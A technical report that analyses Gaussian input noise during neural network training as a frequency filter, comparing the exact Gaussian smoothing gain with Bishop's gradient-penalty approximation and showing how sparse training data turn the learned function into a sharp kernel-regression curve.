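# Gaussian input noise as a spectral regulariser: how it damps the high-frequency parts of a learned function

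## What input noise, frequency and smoothness mean here

Training with input noise means adding small random numbers to a model's inputs during training and changing nothing else. It is a form of regularisation, a way to keep a flexible model from following its training data too closely, and people have used it since at least the early 1990s. Models trained this way tend to be smoother functions of their inputs. Smoothness can be described exactly in terms of waves, an idea that goes back to Joseph Fourier's 1822 work on heat. A function that varies gently contains little fast oscillation. We can therefore study input noise as we would an audio filter, by asking which frequencies it reduces and by how much.

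### A single training step

A model here is a function f with adjustable parameters. Training takes pairs of an input x and a target y and gradually changes the parameters to reduce a loss, usually the squared difference between f(x) and y. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes a variant that adds a new random vector to an input each time it is used and leaves the target unchanged. In this report the random vector is always Gaussian. Its coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the vector's distribution is written N(0, σ²I). The noise level σ has the units of the input, so σ = 0.1 is substantial for an input that ranges from 0 to 1 and negligible for one that ranges from 0 to 1000.

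Training with Gaussian input noise adds a new random number to the input at each step and leaves the target unchanged. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = wx with w = 0.6, the training pair is x = 2 and y = 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. If the draw is 0.13, the model receives 2.13 instead of 2 and outputs 0.6 × 2.13 = 1.278, which is 0.278 above the target. The gradient of the loss ½(f(x) − y)² with respect to w is the error times the input, 0.278 × 2.13 ≈ 0.592, so a step size of 0.1 moves w from 0.6 to about 0.541. Without noise, the same step would have moved w to 0.56. The next time this pair is used, the draw might be −0.06, which would make the input 1.94 while the target stayed at 1.

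Any single draw is an accident, and over many steps the accidents partly cancel. What does not cancel is the average of the noisy loss over all possible draws, and that average differs from the clean loss. The difference is the explicit effect of the noise, a term that Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, use for whatever remains in the loss after this averaging. The leftover randomness still jolts the parameters from step to step, and its influence on the path of training is the implicit effect. (Camuto and colleagues also add noise to the activations, the outputs of a network's intermediate layers. "Input noise" covers only the noise on x.)

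Bishop informally explains that input noise might help because it will "smear out" each data point, making it harder for the network to fit individual points exactly. This is a good intuition, but it doesn't specify which features of the function remain after the smearing.

### Functions as sums of waves

Fourier analysis builds almost any reasonable function by adding up sine waves, each with its own frequency, height and starting point. A wave of height A that completes r cycles per unit of x is A sin(2πrx), or A sin(ωx) if we write ω = 2πr for the angular frequency. Here, frequency means ω unless r appears explicitly. Some papers use r instead. Camuto and colleagues, for example, describe their test waves by r, which runs from 5 to 50 cycles, or ω from about 31 to 314. Confusing the two in a formula containing ω² gives an error of a factor of 4π², or nearly 40.

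Consider a slow wave with a ripple on top, for x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.2 sin(20πx).

The slow wave has r = 1 and ω ≈ 6.28; the ripple has r = 10 and ω ≈ 62.8. By height the ripple is a minor feature. The average of the squared slow wave is 0.5 and that of the squared ripple is 0.02, so the ripple holds about 4% of the total. Now differentiate:

f′(x) = 6.28 cos(2πx) + 12.57 cos(20πx).

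The ripple is a fifth as tall as the slow wave but twice as steep, and it contributes 79.0 of the total average squared slope of 98.7, or 80%. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency ω, so its average squared slope is ω² times its average squared height.

The same thing happens in general. For a function that is not a finite sum of waves, the Fourier transform f̂(ω) = ∫ f(x) e^(−iωx) dx records how much of each frequency the function contains, and one recovers the function by adding the waves back up:

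f(x) = (1/2π) ∫ f̂(ω) e^(iωx) dω.

Here e^(iωx) is shorthand for cos ωx + i sin ωx, a compact way of carrying a wave's height and starting point in one complex number. The derivative of e^(iωx) is iω e^(iωx), so differentiating f amounts to replacing f̂(ω) by iω f̂(ω). Plancherel's theorem, a standard result of 1910, equates the total square of a function with the total square of its transform, up to a constant. Applied to f′, it gives

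∫ f′(x)² dx = (1/2π) ∫ ω² |f̂(ω)|² dω.

With several inputs, ω becomes a vector that points in the direction the wave runs, and its length is how fast the wave oscillates in that direction. The squared slope becomes the squared length of the gradient, and ω² becomes the squared length of ω.

The formula requires f and f′ to decay to zero at large x. A periodic function such as a sine wave never does, so we average over a period instead, and the integral over ω becomes the sum in the worked example. Neural networks do not decay either. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) points out that a network of ReLU units (units that output the larger of zero and their input) may grow linearly without bound, and its Fourier transform then exists only in a generalised sense. Since data occupy a bounded region, we usually restrict the analysis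 to that region.

### Smoothness as a number, and as a penalty

The square root of ∫ f′(x)² dx is the first-order Sobolev seminorm of f. It measures the typical steepness of the function over its whole range. In Fourier terms, it is the size of the spectrum after weighting each component by its frequency. It is about 9.9 for the slow wave with its ripple and 4.4 without the ripple. The full Sobolev norm, as Camuto and colleagues define it, also counts the size of the function itself. The seminorm doesn't, so it is zero for any constant function, and raising a whole curve by ten units doesn't change it.

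For input noise, a smooth function is one that isn't steep, and the seminorm measures this steepness. In mathematics, "smooth" can also refer to how many times a function can be differentiated. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) use the derivative rule in reverse in *Spectral methods* to show that a function with m well-behaved derivatives has Fourier components that shrink at least as fast as 1/ω^m. This bound describes decay at very high frequencies and doesn't determine how steep the function is. The function sin(1000x) is infinitely differentiable but extremely steep, and a ReLU network can be nearly flat despite its kinks.

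A trained model's steepness may matter little in places where no data fall. Camuto and colleagues therefore weight the integral by p(x), the density of the data, so that the score becomes the average squared slope at the points the model receives. This makes the formula more complicated, because the Fourier transform of the density mixes each frequency with its neighbours, but each component keeps its factor of ω.

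Tikhonov regularisation adds a score of this sort to the loss. Bishop writes the general form as E + λΩ, where E is the ordinary error, Ω is a penalty on the model function, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For one input and one output, Tikhonov's penalties are sums of squared derivatives of f, each with a non-negative weight that may vary with x, integrated over an interval. If the sum includes only the first derivative, with a weight of one, Ω is the square of the Sobolev seminorm.

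Suppose the data follow the slow wave and its ripple exactly, and let λ be 0.001. A model that reproduces the data perfectly has zero error and a penalty of 0.0987. A model that leaves out the ripple has a mean squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.0197, for a total of 0.0397. The second model has the lower total, although it fits the data worse, and a model that keeps a little of the ripple has a slightly lower total still.

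When a network has many inputs and outputs, its first derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one entry for each output-input pair. A gradient penalty is a loss term proportional to the sum of the squared entries, averaged over the data. It is Tikhonov regularisation with first derivatives only. Input noise is closely related to such penalties, as the title of Bishop's paper indicates, but how closely depends on assumptions about the size of the noise and the amount of data.

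### Function frequency and spatial frequency

So far ω has described function frequency, which is how fast a function's output oscillates as its input moves. In work on images, "frequency" more often means spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness changes from pixel to pixel within one picture. Narrow stripes have a high spatial frequency, and gradual shading from left to right has a low one. Spatial frequency is a property of the input x, while function frequency is a property of the model f. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024), which also calls function frequency "responsive frequency", states that researchers widely confuse the two. The confusion is understandable because both involve a Fourier transform, one of the image x and the other of f as a function of x.

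The frequency of a pattern in an image is different from the frequency of a classifier's response to that pattern. Let F be a pattern, stored as an image-shaped array of numbers scaled to unit length. To measure how much of F a picture X contains, multiply the two pixel by pixel and add up the products to get c. Suppose the classifier's probability of "cat" is ½(1 + sin ωc). If F is stripes one pixel wide and ω is 0.1, the probability rises only once, from 0.5 to about 0.92, as c goes from 0 to 10, so the classifier responds slowly to a very fine texture. If F is broad left-to-right shading and ω is 10, the probability swings up and down about sixteen times over the same range, so the classifier responds rapidly to about the coarsest feature a picture can have. Gaussian noise on the pixels shifts c by the same typical amount, σ, in both cases.

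Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used waves of this type to perturb training labels, choosing the spatial frequency of the pattern and the function frequency of the wave along it independently. They also needed a way to measure function frequency when the input has thousands of pixels, which makes sampling the function densely infeasible. One of their methods is to blend one image gradually into another along a straight line, record the classifier's output at 50 to 100 points along the way, and take the Fourier transform of that one-dimensional curve.

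Blurring a photograph removes high spatial frequencies from the input x. Belis and colleagues note that the filters of a convolutional network also act on the image, not on the model function, and so take far less compute than filtering the function would. Damping high function frequencies changes the function f, and it can leave a model's use of fine texture intact.

### Spectral bias and generalisation

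Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit the low function frequencies of their target before the high ones. One can look for it by subtracting the target from the model's output at successive stages of training and taking the Fourier transform of the difference. In the set-up that *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes, the low-frequency part of this error shrinks much faster than the high-frequency part. According to the lecture notes, ReLU networks can represent functions with plenty of high-frequency content, and the bias concerns which components training fits first. Suppose the error in the slow wave above halves every 10 steps and the error in the ripple every 1,000. After 100 steps the slow wave is fitted almost perfectly and the ripple has barely begun to appear, so a model stopped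 there looks smooth although nobody added noise or a penalty. After 20,000 steps the ripple is there too. Input noise changes the loss that training minimises, whereas spectral bias is a property of how training minimises it, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a finished network.

Generalisation is a model's performance on data it did not train on. Learning theory distinguishes the empirical risk, the average loss over the training set, from the expected risk, the average loss over the distribution that generates the data. The test error, measured on held-out examples, estimates the expected risk. A model that is too limited misses structure in the data and does badly on both risks. One that is too flexible can reduce the training loss to zero by fitting the measurement errors in its sample, and Bishop describes regularisation as the search for a good compromise between these failures.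 Smoothness is relevant because measurement errors vary erratically from one point to the next, while much of what people want to predict does not. Whether smoothing helps depends on the target. Removing the ripple in the example lowers the test error if a bad sensor caused it, but does harm if the ripple is part of the signal, such as a heartbeat on top of slow breathing.

Knowing that input noise smooths a learned function therefore leaves four questions open for a given model and data set. The first is whether the noise damps every fast component, including the genuine ones, or mainly those that the model introduced between its training points. The second is how strong the damping is. The gain g(ω) measures this as the factor by which a component at frequency ω shrinks or grows (in the simplest case exp(−σ²ω²/2)). The third is where the damping happens in a deep network, since each layer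 is itself a function and input noise might smooth the first layers, the last ones, or only their combination. The fourth is whether the test error falls or rises.

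## One sine wave and unlimited data: the exact filter and the gradient penalty

We can calculate the effect of input noise exactly in a simple case. Suppose there is one input x, the target t(x) is a single sine wave, and the loss is squared error. We have unlimited data spread evenly over x, and the model can fit any reasonable curve. To avoid edge effects, we treat the x axis as a circle of circumference 1, so that a wave with a whole number of cycles joins up with itself.

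### One input, many targets

Let the target be sin(2π·5x), which has r = 5 cycles and its first peak at x = 0.05, and let the noise level be σ = 0.01. During training, the noisy input 0.05 can come from different values of x. If x was 0.05 and the noise was zero, the target is 1. If x was 0.04 and the noise was 0.01, the target is 0.951. Less often, x was 0.03 and the noise was 0.02, and the target is 0.809. The model must give the same output in every case, and under squared error the best output is the average of these targets, weighted by how often each occurs. That average is below 1 because the target is lower on both sides of the peak.

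The general derivation follows the same reasoning. Write n for the noise and φ(n) for its Gaussian density. The noisy loss, averaged over all inputs and all draws, is

L(f) = ½ ∫∫ (f(x + n) − t(x))² φ(n) dn dx.

Now change variables to u = x + n, the input that the model actually receives. Then x = u − n, and

L(f) = ½ ∫ [ ∫ (f(u) − t(u − n))² φ(n) dn ] du.

Inside the square brackets f(u) is just one number, and no other value of f appears there. We can therefore choose the best f(u) separately for each u. Setting the derivative with respect to f(u) to zero gives ∫ (f(u) − t(u − n)) φ(n) dn = 0. Since φ integrates to one,

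f(u) = ∫ t(u − n) φ(n) dn.

This integral is the convolution of the target with the Gaussian, a weighted moving average whose window is a few σ wide. The function that minimises the noisy loss is a blurred copy of the target.

The result goes back to *Regularization using jittered training data* (Reed, Oh and Marks, 1992), which described adding noise to the inputs ("jitter") as "convolutional smoothing of the target function" and stated that jitter is equivalent to a derivative-based regulariser when the noise variance is small. Later that year, *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh) gave a short derivation and an example in which a network trained on a step from 0 to 1 learns the Gaussian cumulative distribution, an S-shaped ramp.

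The even spread of inputs is important here. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, start from a more general rule, that the best output for a noisy input is the expected target given that input. If p(x) is the density of the data, this is

f(u) = ∫ t(x) p(x) φ(u − x) dx / ∫ p(x) φ(u − x) dx.

When p is constant, it cancels and leaves the convolution. Reed and Marks accept the convolution as an approximation when the noise is narrow compared with the range of the data and u is not close to an edge. Near an edge, the approximation fails. If the inputs in the example stop at x = 0, a noisy input at 0 must have come from the right, where the wave is rising, so the best output there is about 0.24 although the target is 0. A similar error occurs wherever the data become denser in one direction, because more of the noisy inputs come from the denser side. A finite training set is the extreme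 case of uneven data, and its behaviour can be quite different.

### From blur to gain

To see what the blur does to a wave, put t(x) = sin(ωx) into the convolution. Since sin(ωu − ωn) = sin(ωu) cos(ωn) − cos(ωu) sin(ωn), we need only the averages of cos(ωn) and sin(ωn) over the noise. The average of sin(ωn) is zero, because positive and negative draws are equally likely. For the cosine, use its power series:

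cos(ωn) = 1 − ω²n²/2 + ω⁴n⁴/24 − ω⁶n⁶/720 + …

The averages of n², n⁴ and n⁶ for a Gaussian are σ², 3σ⁴ and 15σ⁶, so the average of the cosine is

1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − σ⁶ω⁶/48 + … = exp(−σ²ω²/2).

The learned function is therefore exp(−σ²ω²/2) sin(ωu). It has the same frequency and phase as the target, but its amplitude is multiplied by g(ω) = exp(−σ²ω²/2), the gain of the exact Gaussian filter. If the target is a sum of waves, the filter multiplies each wave by its own gain, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

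With several inputs, the gain depends only on the length of the vector ω if the noise is equally strong on every input. *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) gives the version for unequal noise, in which the exponent is minus half the sum of w_j²σ_j², where w_j is the wave's frequency along input j and σ_j is the standard deviation of the noise on that input. If only one of two inputs is noisy, a wave that runs purely along the other is not damped.

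The gain depends on the noise level and the frequency only through their product σω. It is 0.61 at σω = 1 and falls to one half at σω ≈ 1.18, which for σ = 0.01 is a frequency of about 19 cycles per unit. In the earlier example of a slow wave of height 1 with a ten-cycle ripple of height 0.2, noise of σ = 0.01 reduces the slow wave to 0.998 and the ripple to 0.164. Noise of σ = 0.05 reduces the slow wave to 0.952 and nearly removes the ripple, leaving a height of 0.0014.

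The filter acts on everything in the target, including any measurement errors. This problem has no measurement errors to smooth away, so the noise can only make predictions on clean inputs worse. The error it causes, as a fraction of the wave's mean square, is (1 − g)². For σ = 0.01 that is 0.2% at 5 cycles, 50% at 25 and 99% at 50. The noisy training loss doesn't reach zero either. At 25 cycles its lowest possible value is 92% of the loss of a model that always outputs zero, so a noisy loss that levels off early need not mean that training has failed. If the test inputs carry the same noise as the training inputs, the blurred function is the best one available.

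### Bishop's route to a gradient penalty

Bishop reached the smoothing effect from a different direction. He also assumed unlimited data, but he allowed any data density and required the noise to be small. For one input and one output, expand the model around the clean input:

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + n f′(x) + ½n² f″(x).

Substitute this into ½(f(x + n) − t)², multiply out, and average over the noise. Terms in n average to zero and n² averages to σ². Up to that order, the result is

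½(f − t)² + ½σ² [ f′² + (f − t) f″ ].

The f′² term comes from squaring n f′. The other term comes from the cross product of (f − t) and ½n²f″. Squaring a sum doubles its cross products, and this factor of 2 cancels the ½ from the Taylor series, so the two terms in the bracket have equal weight.

Bishop's equation 11 instead has an extra ½ in front of (f − t) f″, and the factor is still there, as a ¼ overall, when he writes that term separately. The extra ½ is a mistake. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) repeated the expansion in *Adding noise to the input of a model* and found equal weights, and Bishop's own formula for the cross-entropy loss gives the matching term its full weight. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) have the same ½ in their restatement in *Staying on the Manifold*. Second-order terms seem to be easy to get wrong here, and Bishop himself notes in a footnote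 that an earlier analysis by Matsuoka had treated them incorrectly. The ½ does not affect Bishop's final formula, because he later discards the term.

He had good reasons to want to eliminate the (f − t) f″ term. Unlike the gradient term f′², which is never negative, it can have either sign, so a training algorithm could keep lowering the total without limit. Second derivatives of a network also take a lot of computation. Rifai and colleagues add that if the predictions are too high or too low on average, the term may favour very large curvature.

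Bishop's argument for dropping it has three steps. Without noise, the function that minimises squared error is the average target at each x, which he writes ⟨t|x⟩. With noise, the minimising function can differ from ⟨t|x⟩ only by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, then, f − ⟨t|x⟩ is of order σ², and since the term already carries a factor of σ² in front, its total contribution is of order σ⁴ and negligible. Individual errors f − t may still be large, Bishop points out, as long as they average out at each x. He concludes that training with small input noise is equivalent to training on clean inputs with the penalty

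½σ² ∫ f′(x)² p(x) dx.

This is the gradient penalty, with the data density as its weight.

The same method works for classifiers. For any loss ℓ(f), the average over small noise adds ½σ²[ℓ″ f′² + ℓ′ f″], where the primes on ℓ are derivatives with respect to the output f. The cross-entropy for a yes-or-no target is −t ln f − (1 − t) ln(1 − f), and its ℓ′ is (f − t)/(f(1 − f)), which again averages to zero when f equals the average target. The average of ℓ″ at that point is 1/(f(1 − f)). What remains is

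½σ² ∫ f′(x)² / (f(1 − f)) p(x) dx.

Bishop notes that this is positive but is not of the Tikhonov form, since its weight depends on the model's own output. The classifier usually computes a score a(x) and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, so f′ = f(1 − f) a′ and the penalty in terms of the score is f(1 − f) a′². The weight on a′² is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and about 0.01 at f = 0.99, so noise mainly flattens the score where the classifier is undecided. The weight on f′² rises with confidence, from 4 to about 101 over the same range, but f′ shrinks enough for a given a′ that the penalty still falls.

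Bishop calls three procedures equivalent for small noise: training with input noise, training on clean inputs with the gradient penalty, and training with neither and then correcting the weights with a formula.

### Two gains for the same noise

The gradient penalty has a gain of its own. For the target sin(ωx) and the model a sin(ωx), the loss with the penalty is proportional to

½(a − 1)² + ½σ²ω²a².

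Its derivative is zero when a − 1 + σ²ω²a = 0, so a = 1/(1 + σ²ω²). If Bishop's equivalence is right, this should agree with exp(−σ²ω²/2) when the noise is small. The table compares the two for σ = 0.01, and also shows the results of halving the penalty's weight and of keeping both terms of the expansion.

| Cycles r | σω | Exact filter, exp(−σ²ω²/2) | Gradient penalty, 1/(1 + σ²ω²) | Half the penalty, 1/(1 + σ²ω²/2) | Both terms kept, 1 − σ²ω²/2 |
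|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 25 | 1.57 | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.448 | −0.234 |
| 50 | 3.14 | 0.007 | 0.092 | 0.168 | −3.93 |

At 25 cycles the filter and the penalty agree almost perfectly, but only because their curves happen to cross at about 25.2 cycles. At 50 cycles the penalty leaves thirteen times as much of the wave as the filter does, since 1/(1 + σ²ω²) falls off only as a power of the frequency. This disagreement doesn't count against Bishop, who assumed small noise. The disagreement at 5 cycles is more of a problem, because the noise there is small and the penalty still removes 9.0% of the wave where the noise removes 4.8%. As σω gets smaller, the ratio approaches two, since to first order the penalty removes σ²ω² and the noise removes σ²ω²/2.

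The discrepancy comes from the term that Bishop dropped. For the model a sin(ωx), the gradient term is proportional to ½σ²ω²a² and the dropped term to ½σ²ω²a(1 − a). The dropped term is zero at a = 1, but its derivative with respect to a is −½σ²ω² there, so it grows as a falls below 1 and opposes the shrinking. The gradient term has derivative σ²ω² there and pushes a downwards. The two derivatives sum to ½σ²ω², which puts the minimum at a = 1 − σ²ω²/2 and matches the exact filter to first order. Bishop was right that the dropped term is negligible at the minimum, but the position of a minimum depends on slopes, and the slope of this term is as large as the effect he was calculating. He claimed that both versions of the loss have the same minimising function, but the amount of damping differs by a factor of two. His formula for correcting the weights has the same fault, because he derives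 it from the reduced penalty.

This also gives an independent test of the printed ½. With that factor, the two terms would together reduce the amplitude of the five-cycle wave by ¾σ²ω² to first order, or about 7.4%. With full weight, the first-order reduction is 4.9%, close to the exact value of 4.8%.

Bishop's penalty is still a reasonable description of the smoothing. It has the right dependence on frequency for small noise, and halving its weight corrects the first-order error, as the table shows, but worsens the match at higher frequencies. Rifai and colleagues compared noise with an explicit Jacobian penalty in networks that classify handwritten digits. On MNIST, the plain network's test error was 1.82%, noise reduced it to 1.33%, and the penalty reduced it to 1.31%. On USPS, both methods reduced the error from 5.74% to 4.85%. These similar results don't establish that noise and the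 penalty have the same gain at each frequency, because the weight of an explicit penalty is a free setting that can compensate for a factor of two, and test error doesn't show which frequencies a network has lost.

There is a deeper difference between noise and a penalty on steepness. If we keep both terms and integrate by parts around the circle, we get

∫ [ f′² + (f − t) f″ ] dx = ∫ t′(x) f′(x) dx.

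With evenly spread inputs, the model's squared slope drops out of the noise term, so the noise adds to the loss only where the model's slope agrees with the target's slope. Suppose that the model contains a fast wiggle of height b and frequency ω that the target lacks. The gradient penalty adds a term proportional to σ²ω²b² to the loss, but the noise adds nothing beyond the ordinary squared error, because randomly shifting evenly spread inputs doesn't change the average of f². With unlimited data, the ordinary error is enough to remove the wiggle.

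An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, concluded that the penalty terms from input noise are "related to, but distinct from" those of the regularisation approaches. One difference, shown by the formula above, is that the noise term depends on the target as well as the model function, while an ordinary regulariser depends only on the model function. An also found that weak noise on the network's output only adds a constant to the loss, so it cannot improve generalisation. For squared error and zero-mean output noise of variance τ², that constant is ½τ². In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on both a regression problem and a classification problem, while noise on the weights helped only on the classification problem.

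Leen (1995), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, studied training on transformed copies of the data with unchanged targets, which includes adding small shifts to the input. Leen found that the resulting regulariser reduces to the simple penalty on changes in the output when the model is unbiased. For the sine wave, the optimum without noise meets this condition, but the noise introduces a bias of σ²t″/2, which is of the same order as the penalty's effect.

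### Averaging the predictions before taking the loss

So far each noisy input has had its own loss. One could instead run the model on many noisy copies of x, average the outputs, and compare that average with the target:

½( average of f(x + n) − t(x) )².

This looks like a less random version of the same procedure, but it has the opposite effect on f. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the identity we need, that averaging a function over Gaussian perturbations of its input is the same as convolving it with the Gaussian. The averaged output of the model a sin(ωx) is therefore g·a sin(ωx). Training makes this equal to the target, so g·a = 1 and

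a = 1/g = exp(+σ²ω²/2).

The averaged prediction now matches the target exactly, but the underlying function f is sharper than the target. For σ = 0.01, its height is 1.05 at 5 cycles, 3.43 at 25 and 139 at 50. Using f on clean inputs produces these exaggerated waves. For some targets, such as a step, no function f blurs into the target exactly, because the waves that make up a step shrink only as 1/ω while the factor exp(σ²ω²/2) grows far faster.

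The two losses differ by a variance. For any random quantity, the average squared distance from a target is the squared distance of its mean plus its variance, so

average of (f(x + n) − t)² = (average of f(x + n) − t)² + variance of f(x + n).

Ordinary noisy training minimises the whole right-hand side, including the variance, which damps the wave and is missing from the error of the averaged prediction. For small noise the variance is σ²f′², which becomes Bishop's gradient term once multiplied by the ½ in his half-squared loss. The (f − t) f″ term that he dropped comes from the squared distance between the mean and the target, and it sharpens the wave. The variance alone would lower the wave's amplitude by a fraction σ²ω², and the sharpening raises it by σ²ω²/2, so the net reduction is σ²ω²/2, the same as for the exact filter. Reed and Marks keep the second-derivative term in an appendix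 to their book and interpret it as a measure of how far the average of the surrounding values differs from the value at the point. They conclude that jitter favours both small derivatives and a local average close to the target, which correspond to the damping and the sharpening.

We can also ask what happens with a finite number K of noisy copies, whose outputs are averaged before the loss. The variance then shrinks by a factor of K, and the best height is

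a = g / (g² + (1 − g²)/K).

| Noisy copies averaged | 5 cycles | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.291 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.537 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.040 | 1.652 | 0.072 |
| Unlimited | 1.051 | 3.434 | 139 |

With two copies, the damping and the sharpening cancel to first order, and the five-cycle wave is almost unchanged. With ten, the model amplifies the middle frequency and still suppresses the highest one. Averaging K separate losses makes training less random but doesn't change the gains in the top row.

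The distinction has practical consequences in computer graphics. *Stochastic Preconditioning for Neural Field Optimization* (Ling, Nimier-David and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the coordinates at which it queries a neural field, a function, usually a network, that maps a position to a value such as the colour of an image there. Ling and colleagues always use one noisy sample per query and describe this as a stochastic approximation to optimising through the blurred field. Under squared error the two objectives differ, because the expected loss with one sample also penalises the variance of the field's output under the noise. When they fit one- and two-dimensional signals this way, the field itself comes out blurred and closely matches the true signal under the same blur. This agrees with the single-sample formula, whereas optimising through an averaged field would have produced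 a field sharper than the signal.

Training would probably never get that far. Under the averaged loss, gradient descent closes the gap in a wave's height at a rate proportional to g². At 50 cycles, with σ = 0.01, this is about 19,000 times slower than for a constant. Ling and colleagues suggest that their method fits low frequencies first because damping the high-frequency components also damps their gradients.

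There is a third place to put the average, after training. A network that has fitted the target on clean inputs, and whose outputs we then average over input noise, gives g sin(ωx), the same function that noisy training produces. Reed and colleagues found a way to compute this average without sampling, for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. They used the Gaussian cumulative distribution as the hidden units' response, because its shape survives a Gaussian blur. The whole effect of the noise is then to replace each hidden unit's weight vector w by

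w / √(1 + σ²|w|²).

The scaling hardly changes small weights but shrinks large ones until their length is at most 1/σ, which limits how steeply each unit can respond. In a test with two inputs, three hidden units and σ = 0.1, the scaled network's output differed from an average over 2000 noisy samples per grid point by a root-mean-square of 0.0145. The scaling took a few seconds and the sampling about 20 hours on a 1992 personal computer. The method does not carry over exactly to networks with more layers.

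### Heat flow and the limits of the Taylor expansion

The average of f(x + n) over Gaussian noise also solves one of the oldest equations in physics. Let s = σ² and let F(x, s) be the average. Then

∂F/∂s = ½ ∂²F/∂x².

This is the heat equation. If f is the initial temperature along a thin rod, F is the temperature after a time s, and narrow hot and cold stripes even out long before broad ones. The Gaussian that spreads the initial temperature is called the heat kernel. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, connected Gaussian input noise to the heat kernel and used it to examine where the usual Taylor expansions are valid. They found that the approximation's quality depends on global smoothness properties of the network.

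Keeping only f + ½σ²f″ amounts to taking one large step along the heat equation at the initial rate of change. For a sine wave, this step multiplies the amplitude by 1 − σ²ω²/2, which is accurate when σω is well below 1, negative when σω exceeds 1.41, and −3.93 for the wave with 50 cycles. Adding more terms of the series helps only slowly, because for that wave the terms grow to about 25 in size before they shrink, and they must cancel to leave the exact factor of 0.007.

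The gradient penalty corresponds to a different kind of step, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step. A step of length σ² has gain 1/(1 + σ²ω²/2), so a penalty of weight σ² runs the heat flow for twice the correct time. Such a step never turns a wave upside down or makes it larger, so the penalty is safe at any noise level, even where it is inaccurate. Many small steps of this kind in sequence converge to the exact filter.

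Rifai and colleagues expand the squared error to fourth order and obtain a penalty on the squared second derivative with weight ¼σ⁴. They take the average of n⁴ to be σ⁴, but for Gaussian noise n it is 3σ⁴, which raises the weight to ¾σ⁴ for a single input.

Grandvalet and colleagues worked with the noisy cost, which is less smooth than the function because squaring a wave doubles its frequency. An expansion of the squared error at a single data point therefore depends on 2σω. For the five-cycle wave and σ = 0.01, 2σω is 0.63, and the first-order estimate of how much the noise damps the squared wave is 0.197, about 10% above the exact value of 0.179.

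The function must be smooth everywhere because a Taylor expansion uses only the derivatives at a single point, while the noise can move the input some distance away. For example, a ReLU unit with its kink at zero has zero output and zero derivatives at x = −0.01, so an expansion of any order gives an average output of zero under noise. With σ = 0.01 the true average is 0.0008, because about one draw in six moves the input past the kink. In a ReLU network, the (f − t) f″ term contributes to the average over all inputs, concentrated at the kinks. It seems to vanish automatically because f″ is zero at almost every data point.

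The heat-kernel view also applies to the randomness left after averaging. Grandvalet and colleagues bounded how far the randomly perturbed cost deviates from its mean, assuming that the network is globally smooth. A standard result about Gaussian variables illustrates this kind of bound. If the slope of f never exceeds S, the probability that f(x + n) lies more than d from its average is at most 2 exp(−d²/(2S²σ²)), regardless of the number of inputs. With S = 2 and σ = 0.01, a deviation of more than 0.08 happens less than once in a thousand draws. A steep function has no such guarantee, so Grandvalet and colleagues suggested that combining input noise with a penalty on roughness might help. Rifai and colleagues later combined input noise with a penalty on the Jacobian, which gave the lowest test error in their comparison on all three sets of digits, including 1.19% on MNIST.

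## A handful of training points: when small noise makes a function sharper

The exact filter assumes training data at every input. With only a handful of training points, the same noise can make the learned function sharper instead of smoother. The function that minimises the noisy loss then becomes steeper as the noise gets weaker, and for weak noise it is much steeper than a straight line between neighbouring points.

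### The best function for a finite training set

Suppose we have m training pairs (x_i, y_i) and let f be any function at all. The noisy loss, averaged over the draws, is

L(f) = (1/2m) Σ_i ∫ (f(x_i + n) − y_i)² φ(n) dn.

Substituting u = x_i + n, as before, gives

L(f) = (1/2m) ∫ [ Σ_i φ(u − x_i) (f(u) − y_i)² ] du.

A noisy input u could have come from any of the m points. The bracket adds up the squared errors for all of them, each weighted by how likely the noise is to carry that point to u. We can again choose f(u) separately at each u, and the best choice is

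f(u) = Σ_i y_i φ(u − x_i) / Σ_i φ(u − x_i).

This is an average of the training targets, weighted by a Gaussian of width σ centred on u. It is also the earlier formula for uneven data, with the density p concentrated at the m points. Statisticians call it kernel regression, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after Nadaraya and Watson, who published it in 1964. Koistinen and Holmstrom derived it in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* (1991) as the function that a network tends to approximate when trained on noisy copies of its data. They found the same formula when zero-mean noise is also added to the targets.

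Reed and Marks describe the result as interpolation among the training points by a smooth function of distance. The weights are smooth, but the output depends on their ratio, which can change very quickly.

### Two points

Let the training set be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The formula simplifies to

f(z) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2z)/(2σ²))).

This is an S-shaped logistic curve centred on z = 0.5, where its slope is 1/(4σ²). At σ = 0.1 that slope is 25, compared with 1 for a straight line through the two points.

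| Noise level σ | Output at 0 (target 0) | Output at 0.4 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.00005 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.168 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.401 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

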